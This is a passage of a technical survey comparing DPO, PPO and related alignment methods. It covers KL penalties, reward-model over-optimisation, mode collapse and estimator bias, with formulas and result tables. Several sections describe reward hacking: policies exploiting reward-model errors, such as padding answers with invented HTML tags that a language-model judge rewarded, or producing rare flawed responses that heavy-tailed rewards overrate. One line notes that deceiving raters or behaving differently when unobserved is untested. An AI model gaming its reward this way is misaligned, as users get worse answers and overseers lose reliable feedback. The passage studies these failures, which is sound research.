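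The test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the Pythia model generated no correct routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

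This shows that the implicit reward can be accurate even when a task is very hard to perform. It doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues, who want to explain why offline policies write worse responses as well as why they rank responses less accurately. A model that recognises correct routes but can't produce one is an extreme case of the gap they describe.

### Earlier comparisons

The original DPO paper found that DPO beat PPO, whereas most later work found the opposite. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones more often than it did PPO's. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. DPO also led by 36% to 26% on news articles, which neither method had trained on.

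A year later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reversed this result by tuning PPO more carefully. They tested dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and competitive programming with models of up to 34 billion parameters. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, then trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with both methods on five datasets. PPO had the higher average score on all five, but by only 0.7 points overall.

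| Comparison | Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries, wins against human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues | Dialogue, wins against each other (28% ties) | 30% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | CodeContests, programming problems solved | 0% | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Average over 11 benchmarks, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

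The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. The average scores of Ivison and colleagues' DPO models ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, depending on which of 14 datasets they were trained on.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline IPO at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They used four datasets and an 11-billion-parameter model in place of the raters. Online training generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. They then trained offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order, but this still fell well short of online training on three of the four datasets.

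Pairs written by the final online policy also improved the offline model only slightly, even though that policy was much better than the starting model. Data from a policy close to the one in training did help. Broad coverage and good responses are therefore not enough by themselves, and Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling itself matters. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how it could help when the labels add no new information. Both can be right, because the replay experiment shows an effect without identifying its mechanism.

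The same experiments also show that the accuracy of implicit rewards cannot fully explain response quality. Offline training raised the policies' accuracy at picking the preferred response from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online policies stayed just below 50% on the same pairs but wrote better responses.

### Does reward-model quality explain the conflict?

Rafailov and colleagues ran a test on film reviews in which DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even though PPO received the true reward. A poor reward model could have held PPO back in the other early experiments, but not in this one, so PPO must have been optimising the reward badly.

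Xu and colleagues' programming results point the same way. Their reward came from running the code on test cases, which is close to perfect feedback. With basic settings, PPO reduced the share of introductory problems the model solved in APPS, another programming benchmark, from 38.6% to 18.0%. With the same test-case feedback, PPO reached 44.4% when they normalised the rewards within each batch, used larger batches and slowly updated the reference policy.

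DPO's results depend just as much on its set-up. In their safety experiments, Xu and colleagues raised its share of safe responses from 55.4% to 95.8% by fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses from the same dataset and removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe. DPO's score of zero on CodeContests came from a version trained on a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. A version trained on the model's own programs solved 3.2% of the problems, still far below the 15.2% that the model solved without DPO.

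Ivison and colleagues varied the reward model. In the table below, RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K after PPO | Average over all benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, trained on mixed data | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
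| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, trained on mixed data | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger UltraFeedback reward model helped with maths, but the reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy on average. Reward-model quality probably matters for some tasks, and RewardBench may be a poor measure of it. Tuning and data explain more of the disagreement between these papers than reward-model quality does. None of the papers repeated the 2023 summarisation test with a better reward model as the only change, so exactly how much of the disagreement the reward model explains is unknown.

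### Regression in place of reinforcement learning

A more recent comparison favours a method that is neither DPO nor PPO. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR). It samples several responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, scores them, and then fine-tunes the policy to imitate them, giving each response the weight

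$$w = \min\left\{\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A/\beta},\ 20\right\}.$$

$A$ is the response's advantage, or how far its score exceeds the average for that prompt, rescaled by the spread of advantages in the batch. The formula comes from an objective with two KL penalties, one for moving away from the reference policy and one for moving away from the current policy. $\alpha$ is the first penalty's share. DAR needs no value network or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it needs a score for every new response, which makes it closer to RLHF than to offline DPO.

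He and colleagues compared DAR with other methods on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. RLOO and GRPO in the table are reinforcement learning algorithms that, like DAR, replace PPO's value network with an average over several responses to the same prompt. A large Qwen model supplied all the feedback, and a GPT model judged how often each policy beat its starting point.

| Method | Mean win rate, Qwen2-7B | Mean win rate, Qwen2.5-7B | GPU minutes per batch |
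|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 75.5% | – | – |
| Online DPO | 83.6% | – | – |
| PPO | 78.8% | 65.0% | 14.1 |
| RLOO | 83.5% | 76.7% | 12.7 |
| GRPO | 85.2% | 75.2% | 12.9 |
| DAR | 92.4% | 82.6% | 12.5 |

In the comparison by He et al., online DPO beats PPO, so PPO's advantage in the 2024 comparisons came more from online training than from PPO itself. However, He et al. found PPO sensitive to its settings and gave it a value network much smaller than the policy, so their version of PPO may not have been a strong baseline.

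DAR's lead on Qwen2-7B comes mainly from summarisation, where it won 98% of comparisons and GRPO won 83%. On harmlessness the two were nearly level, at 85.8% and 85.5%. DAR and the reinforcement learning methods also used a different kind of feedback from online DPO: scores out of ten rather than pairwise choices. The Qwen model's scores agreed with human preferences more often than its pairwise choices did.

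With $\beta=0.05$, an advantage of only 0.15 standard deviations gives a weight of $e^3\approx 20$, which reaches the cap, while an advantage of $-0.15$ gives a weight of 0.05. This suggests that, leaving aside the reference term, DAR in these runs came close to imitating all its better-than-average responses equally and ignoring the rest.

In a separate test with a reward model trained on human preferences, the differences were much smaller. DAR scored 8.54 out of ten on MT-Bench, GRPO 8.43 and the starting model 8.33. DAR is also only slightly faster, taking about 11% less time per batch than PPO and 1% less than RLOO, but it needed only about half as many annotations as online DPO to converge.

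### Win rates and alignment

A win rate can depend on the judge's instructions. DPO's summaries beat PPO's 47% of the time when Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Their human raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these pairs, so neither figure is obviously wrong.

A model can become less safe even as its general quality improves. Ivison and colleagues trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between chatbots. Instruction following improved under both methods, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. The volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses, and both models learned that preference. PPO's reported average safety advantage of 2.3 points over DPO comes from this one dataset. On the other four, PPO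 was slightly ahead once and slightly behind three times.

Xu and colleagues measured safety and helpfulness separately. With Llama 2, 99.5% of responses were safe after PPO and 99.9% after repeated rounds of online DPO, but PPO's responses were much more helpful. Separate scores are more informative than a single win rate, though the graders were still models trained on the same kind of preference data. None of these comparisons tests whether a policy deceives its raters or behaves differently when it expects no one to check. They show how well each method optimises the feedback, but are only indirect evidence of whether the resulting model is aligned.

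### What developers use

Swamy and colleagues observe that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model first, citing GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. Llama 3 is only a partial example, because Meta used its reward model to select responses for fine-tuning and then trained the policy with DPO. Developers who described their methods in 2025 also tended to combine several techniques.

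| Model | Order of stages after pretraining | Where preferences come in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, more fine-tuning, broader reinforcement learning | Reward models in the last stage |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | Fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, DPO | DPO in the last stage, to fix remaining problems with response quality |
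| Qwen3, largest models (May 2025) | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, more fine-tuning, broader reinforcement learning | A reward model in the last stage, alongside fixed rules |
| Olmo 3 Think (November 2025) | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | DPO in the middle, on pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model |

Developers have no standard order for DPO and reinforcement learning. Ai2, which makes Olmo, put DPO first, and Meta put it second. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, used learned reward models and no DPO stage. Much of the reinforcement learning in these recipes uses rewards from checking answers, so its popularity is not evidence that learned reward models beat DPO on human preferences. The recipes are at least a year old, and developers change them often.

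OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 mentions RLHF but omits the training details. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5 says that the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but does not explain how training uses human comparisons. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback and Constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback based on written principles, but does not specify the algorithms or the order of the stages.

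## What does the KL penalty protect against, and where does it fail?

A reward model's scores are most reliable for responses like those that raters compared, which usually come from the reference policy or a similar model. Developers add the KL penalty to keep the policy producing such responses, so that training doesn't push it towards responses whose high scores have little support in the comparison data.

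For the KL penalty to work, the reward model's errors have to stay modest while the policy's divergence from the reference is small. The reference also has to behave acceptably, since the penalty pulls the policy towards everything the reference does. Neither condition follows from the penalty's mathematics. In the earlier coverage example, a policy only 10 nats from the reference wrote a response that the reference would almost never write.

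### Measuring over-optimisation

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true reward they could observe, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. On these labels they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies. With PPO, the gain in gold score followed the curve

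$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set-up. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, for instance, the peak is a gain of 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and by 55 nats the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies had about the same $a$ but a smaller $b$. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 in this example moves the peak to 20 nats and raises it to 1.79.

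No single number of nats is safe for every method. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and found that PPO used far more KL for the same improvement. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied $\beta$, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, widening the gap between them. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the drift from the reference, even when $\beta$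 is zero.

The formula gives a reason to collect fresh labels. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times along the way, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same, the predicted gain rises by $b\,d\log k$. In the first example, four rounds would add 1.9 to a gain of 1.36. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same curve fits DPO and related methods.

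More comparisons improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, and prove that no policy can gain more than

$$\tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

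where $K$ is the permitted divergence in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because raising the average of a normal distribution by $k$ standard deviations costs $k^2/2$ nats. The second holds because the best of $m$ independent draws is only about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference gains nothing. The ceiling also rises very slowly with data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it by 38%.

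The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. The data do clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$.

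Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from the reference instead of training a policy, so the results may not carry over to PPO. Their theory also predicts that true reward levels off rather than falls, because the proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the expected true reward always equals the expected score. True reward falls only when the reward model is overconfident about responses it has little data on.

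### When rare errors are enormous

If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, a KL divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that no such limit exists when the reward has a heavy upper tail, meaning the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than any exponential.

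Suppose a reward model gives 10,000 points to any response with some odd flaw and about 0 to everything else. The reference policy writes a flawed response once in a million times. For a policy that does so 1% of the time, the divergence is

$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.082\ \text{nats}.$$

The average learned reward rises by 100, but nothing improves for users, who get a flawed response one time in a hundred and the reference model's usual responses otherwise.

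At $\beta=1$, the penalty subtracts only 0.08 from this gain of 100, and the optimal policy almost always writes flawed responses. Keeping them below 1% would require a $\beta$ of about 1,080. If ordinary good and bad responses differ by only a point or two in reward, a penalty this strong would leave the policy almost identical to the reference.

If the reward has a true heavy tail under the reference policy, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in average reward can shrink towards zero. For example, if the reference's chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ and a policy raises that chance to $100/t$, the average reward rises by at least 100. The divergence is 0.22 nats for $t=10{,}000$ and 0.003 nats for $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If true utility has a light tail, a divergence this small cannot change its average much. A heavy upper tail in the reward also makes $Z(x)$ infinite for every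 $\beta$, so the regularised objective has no maximum and the exact solution does not exist.

These theorems prove that such policies exist, but they don't show that training will find them. In two million samples, the reference policy would produce the flawed response only about twice, but a single reward of 10,000 is a very large training signal.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring counterpart for a learned reward that equals true utility plus an error. If both have light tails, the error is independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the expected utility of the optimal policy grow without bound. For example, if utility and error are independent standard normal variables, the optimal policy has an average utility of 1 and an average learned reward of 2 at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=0.5$ these double to 2 and 4. Error always accounts for half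 of the gain in learned reward, but true utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

Independence is a strong assumption. Gao and colleagues mention length as a way it can fail: if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Errors can cause trouble even if they average out to zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model scores responses within one standard deviation of average quality with a lot of noise and all others exactly. The most extreme scores then belong to mediocre responses that happened to get a large positive error. Strong optimisation picks those, and average utility never gets above one standard deviation. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but for their numbers it works out at one.)

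"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings raised Starling's score by only about 1.9 points, and the string it found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence. These results are only weak evidence against heavy tails, because a sample of 16,000 has less than a 2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million flaw and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

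The light tails also make Gao and colleagues' results harder to explain, because light-tailed, independent errors should not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments probably depended on quality. If so, over-optimisation can happen without heavy tails, and ruling them out doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise.

Developers can rule out infinite rewards by capping the score. With a cap of 5 points in the flaw example, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ gives the flawed response about 0.015% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ it still gives that response almost every time, so developers need a suitable $\beta$ even with a cap. A cap can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

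### When the reference policy is at fault

The KL penalty can also fail when the reference policy sometimes behaves badly, because it discourages a behaviour only according to how rare it is under the reference. A policy that always shows a behaviour with reference probability $q$ has a divergence of at least $\log(1/q)$. That is 4.6 nats if the reference shows the behaviour 1% of the time, and 6.9 nats if it does so 0.1% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their policies 6 to 10 nats, so a penalty of ordinary strength can let an occasional bad behaviour become constant if the reward model favours it.

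A careful choice of reference may not solve this. A pretrained language model predicts what people would write, which is different from being a policy that someone has reason to trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses algorithmic information theory to show that a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent even when the reference is a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy. A Bayesian predictor with limited data has to leave some probability on actions that the trusted policy would never take, because it can't rule them out. A capable optimiser can then take those actions while keeping the KL divergence moderate.

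In 2024, Cohen and colleagues considered existing systems too weak to show exactly this failure, but they fine-tuned a language model and found signs that the theory is plausibly relevant in practice. They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that uncertainty about whether the trusted policy would do something becomes a reason not to do it.

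A milder version of the problem is that the penalty also preserves the reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, if the reference is sometimes wrong, the regularised optimum is sometimes wrong too, for every positive $\beta$. If the reference answers 20% of questions correctly and a correct answer earns 1 point, the optimum at $\beta=1$ is correct only 40% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, though, it is wrong only 0.02% of the time, so the theorem matters mainly when the penalty is strong. The paper proposes applying the penalty only to the relative frequencies of correct answers. The policy can then stop making mistakes without being penalised, while keeping the reference's mix of correct solutions. This requires a way to check answers, which developers training on human preferences usually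 lack.

### Loss of diversity

Ziegler and colleagues hoped the penalty would keep the policy's output varied. GX-Chen and colleagues took the opposite view in the title of their ICLR 2026 paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse means a policy produces only a few of the many possible good responses.

The objective itself can lead to this. Its exact optimum multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards. If one response scores 0.1 more than another, the factor is 2.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. With a weak penalty, a trivial difference in score is therefore enough to almost eliminate a good response. In the Bayesian terms of *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), a small $\beta$ makes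 the evidence strong enough to override almost any prior. When two responses have exactly the same reward, the optimum keeps their original odds, so a solution that was rare under the reference stays rare relative to the common one, however good it is.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to the way training works without a penalty. They model gradient ascent on the expected reward when a softmax over a list of outcomes determines the probabilities $p$. The log-odds of outcomes $i$ and $j$ then change at the rate

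$$p_iA_i - p_jA_j,$$

where $A$ is how far an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers make up the rest. Both correct answers earn 1 and the average is 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.6. The log-odds between them still grow at a rate of 0.12 in favour of the more common answer, simply because the policy samples it more often.

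Sinha and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. This understates the penalty's effect when rewards are equal, since the exact regularised optimum would restore the original odds of three to one. They instead divide each outcome's reward by its frequency in the batch, so that the policy ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their reward. In a grid world with several equally good endpoints, this method found all of them, while the standard method found one. Choosing responses in proportion to reward seems less suitable for a chatbot, because a response half as good as another would still appear half as often.

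The direction of the divergence also affects how strongly it penalises lost diversity. Suppose the reference uses two methods of solving a problem equally often, and the trained policy almost or entirely stops using one. The ordinary penalty, which averages over the trained policy's responses, is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL divergence averages over the reference's responses, and is 2.8 nats if the trained policy still uses that method 0.1% of the time and infinite if it never does.

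Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both directions of the KL divergence in a model trained on maths problems with automatically checked answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on the school maths competition AIME 2024 was about to decline, made that checkpoint the reference, and continued training with penalties of different strengths. Penalties with $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. With $\beta=1$, the model stayed stable but stopped improving. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the ordinary KL divergence but reduced the forward KL much less, as one would expect if the policy were dropping some of its earlier solution methods. As a remedy, they propose including one correct answer from the reference in every batch of answers to a problem.

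### Biased estimates of the penalty

All of these arguments assume that training optimises the intended objective. Often it doesn't. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and an estimate with the right average value can still give the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators. For a sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The estimators are

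$$\text{K1}=-\log\rho, \qquad \text{K3}=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

Both have the right average. K3 is never negative and usually less noisy, so many developers prefer it.

When the policy changes, the KL divergence changes for two reasons: each token gets a different log-ratio, and the policy samples different tokens. Differentiating the estimate as part of the loss captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages exactly zero because probabilities sum to one. K1 therefore works correctly in the reward, but in the loss it adds noise and, on average, no penalty.

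| Estimator and placement | Average effect | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | The intended penalty | Stable, with the best test scores |
| K1 in the loss | No penalty | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | The intended penalty plus a push away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse at every β tried |
| K3 in the loss | A forward KL penalty on each token | Stable, with lower test scores |

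The results come from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained on maths problems with checked answers. With Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, using K1 in the reward gave relative improvements of 6% on maths and 19% on science questions over using K3 in the loss. With Llama, the advantage was larger on maths than on science.

GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, uses K3 in the loss as standard. Training this way would not converge to the optimum $\pi^*$ derived earlier, even if it continued indefinitely, so theorems about that optimum don't strictly apply to the resulting models.

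Researchers disagree about what to use instead. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) agree that K3 in the loss has a forward KL gradient, but they recommend keeping a per-token penalty in the loss with a corrected estimator. K1 in the reward penalises each token for all the divergence that follows it, which they argue doesn't help when a model reasons at length and the reward is reliable. Their penalty is a different objective from the one Shah and colleagues set out to estimate, so both recommendations could be right for their own purposes.

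### Moving the reference and avoiding sharp peaks

Developers can update the reference during training if a fixed one holds the policy back. Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a running average of the policy's recent weights. Together with their new estimator, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% under GRPO to 53.9%. A 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, where it answers questions with the help of a search engine, rose from 29.7% to 45.8%.

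A cruder approach, the reference reset, replaces the reference with the current policy every so many steps. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets can work better than a weaker penalty, although Kim and colleagues' calculation implies they should be no better. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a gold reward model. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62% with a fixed reference to 78%, and no fixed $\beta$ they tried matched this. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, scored about 82% with or without resets.

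Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the reward around the policy. Similar responses should have similar true quality, so if a small change to the policy makes the learned reward drop sharply, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the reward model. They observed that, late in each round between resets, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to small changes in its weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses.

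This suggests penalising large gradients directly. Their gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\pi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is now the expected learned reward with no KL term and $\gamma$ sets the strength. It needs a second gradient calculation at slightly altered weights. In one of their set-ups this lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost when generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. They tuned each method separately and compared win rates on general instructions:

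| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty clearly helped here, even though all the runs used early stopping. This conflicts with the idea that the penalty is only a form of early stopping, and supports Gao and colleagues' warning that their result might depend on the training settings. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements, so a policy that learned any of its mistaken preferences would score higher for doing so.

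The theory behind gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which a language model doesn't have. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a reward model can be wrong over a broad, flat region, and gradient regularisation could then make the problem worse. A consistent preference for long or flattering answers might be such an error. Updating the reference policy still risks the drift that Kim and colleagues warned about.

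### Penalising states instead of actions

A KL penalty on actions can also be small when the consequences change a lot. For example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and its reference policy enters a restricted area at the first step 1% of the time and then stays there. A policy that always enters, but otherwise matches the reference, differs in only one action. Its KL divergence from the reference is 4.6 nats, or less than 0.005 per step, yet it spends almost all its time in an area the reference rarely enters.

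Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed in 2024 to penalise changes in state occupancy instead, meaning how often the agent is in each situation. According to Kwa and colleagues, the 2024 paper showed that a KL penalty between action distributions can be ineffective. In the example, an occupancy penalty would count the move into the restricted area in full instead of averaging it over 1,000 steps. The choice of penalty matters less for a chatbot's single reply, where the only state is the text so far and the KL divergence of the whole response already adds up the changes at every token. An occupancy penalty also doesn't fix heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues note that their result applies to a KL divergence between occupancies too, since an agent can very rarely visit a state whose reward is vastly overestimated and still collect an enormous average reward.

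### Why some developers drop the penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models with little or no KL penalty. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has none, and GLM-4.5 and Olmo were trained without one. DeepSeek-R1 used a $\beta$ of only 0.001. When a program checks the final answer, the reward is as accurate far from the reference as it is nearby, so the main argument for the penalty does not apply. A policy that learns to reason at length may also need to move far from its starting point, and the penalty slows this down.

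Ackermann and colleagues show, with experiments on the maths problems of GSM8K, why this can work and why it doesn't carry over to learned rewards. They trained the same models on the same problems, using as feedback either an exact check of the answer or a score from 1 to 5 given by a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the correct answer. The table gives the true accuracy after training.

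| Feedback | Model | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Qwen 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Exact check | Qwen 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | Qwen 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | Qwen 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With exact checks, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the language-model judge and no regularisation, the larger model fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fill their answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

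Unrestricted training can do harm even when the reward comes from an exact check. Huang and colleagues trained a model whose reward kept rising on its training problems while its score on new problems fell. Training on one kind of task can also erode abilities that the reward does not measure. A KL penalty can help preserve those abilities, but it also hinders improvement on the trained task.

A reward model trained on human preferences is more like the language-model judge than the exact check, because a policy can raise its score without giving a better answer. Successful training without a KL penalty when answers can be checked exactly is therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty in RLHF. The restraint may not have to be a KL penalty, though, since gradient regularisation did better with both kinds of feedback. The reward model also inherits any mistakes in the raters' choices,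 and staying close to the reference does not correct them.

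## Do methods without a reward model escape over-optimisation?

In two-stage RLHF, over-optimisation happens when a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. Direct methods such as DPO also over-optimise, even though they train no reward model. Their policies improve for a while and then get worse.

### How win rates rise and fall

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues established this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

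Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew, much as Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. When β was small, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then fell as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The win rate fell less under IPO than under DPO and SLiC, and with the largest model it hardly fell at all.

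Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in one run could be noise. But the same shape recurred across losses and model sizes, and again with Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset. The evidence for an exact formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well.

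Developers could avoid the decline by stopping training at the peak, but the usual training statistics don't show where it is. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response was almost unrelated to the win rate. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and the relation disappeared within each model size. Training loss was no better at predicting the win rate.

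Two later studies confirm the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B on summaries. They used a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to grade the results, so bias in GPT-4's judgements can't explain the decline. With a weak penalty, DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but over several passes through the data. They also found that stopping DPO at its lowest evaluation loss doesn't select the best checkpoint. The decline therefore also occurs in somewhat larger models, and its timing varies a lot with the set-up.

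### Why it happens without a reward model

Offline DPO does not score new outputs, but training can still shift probability to text that nobody compared without increasing the loss, as in the earlier example with an unseen response. The same network is also both the policy and the reward function, so any error in the implicit reward for unseen text immediately changes what the model writes.

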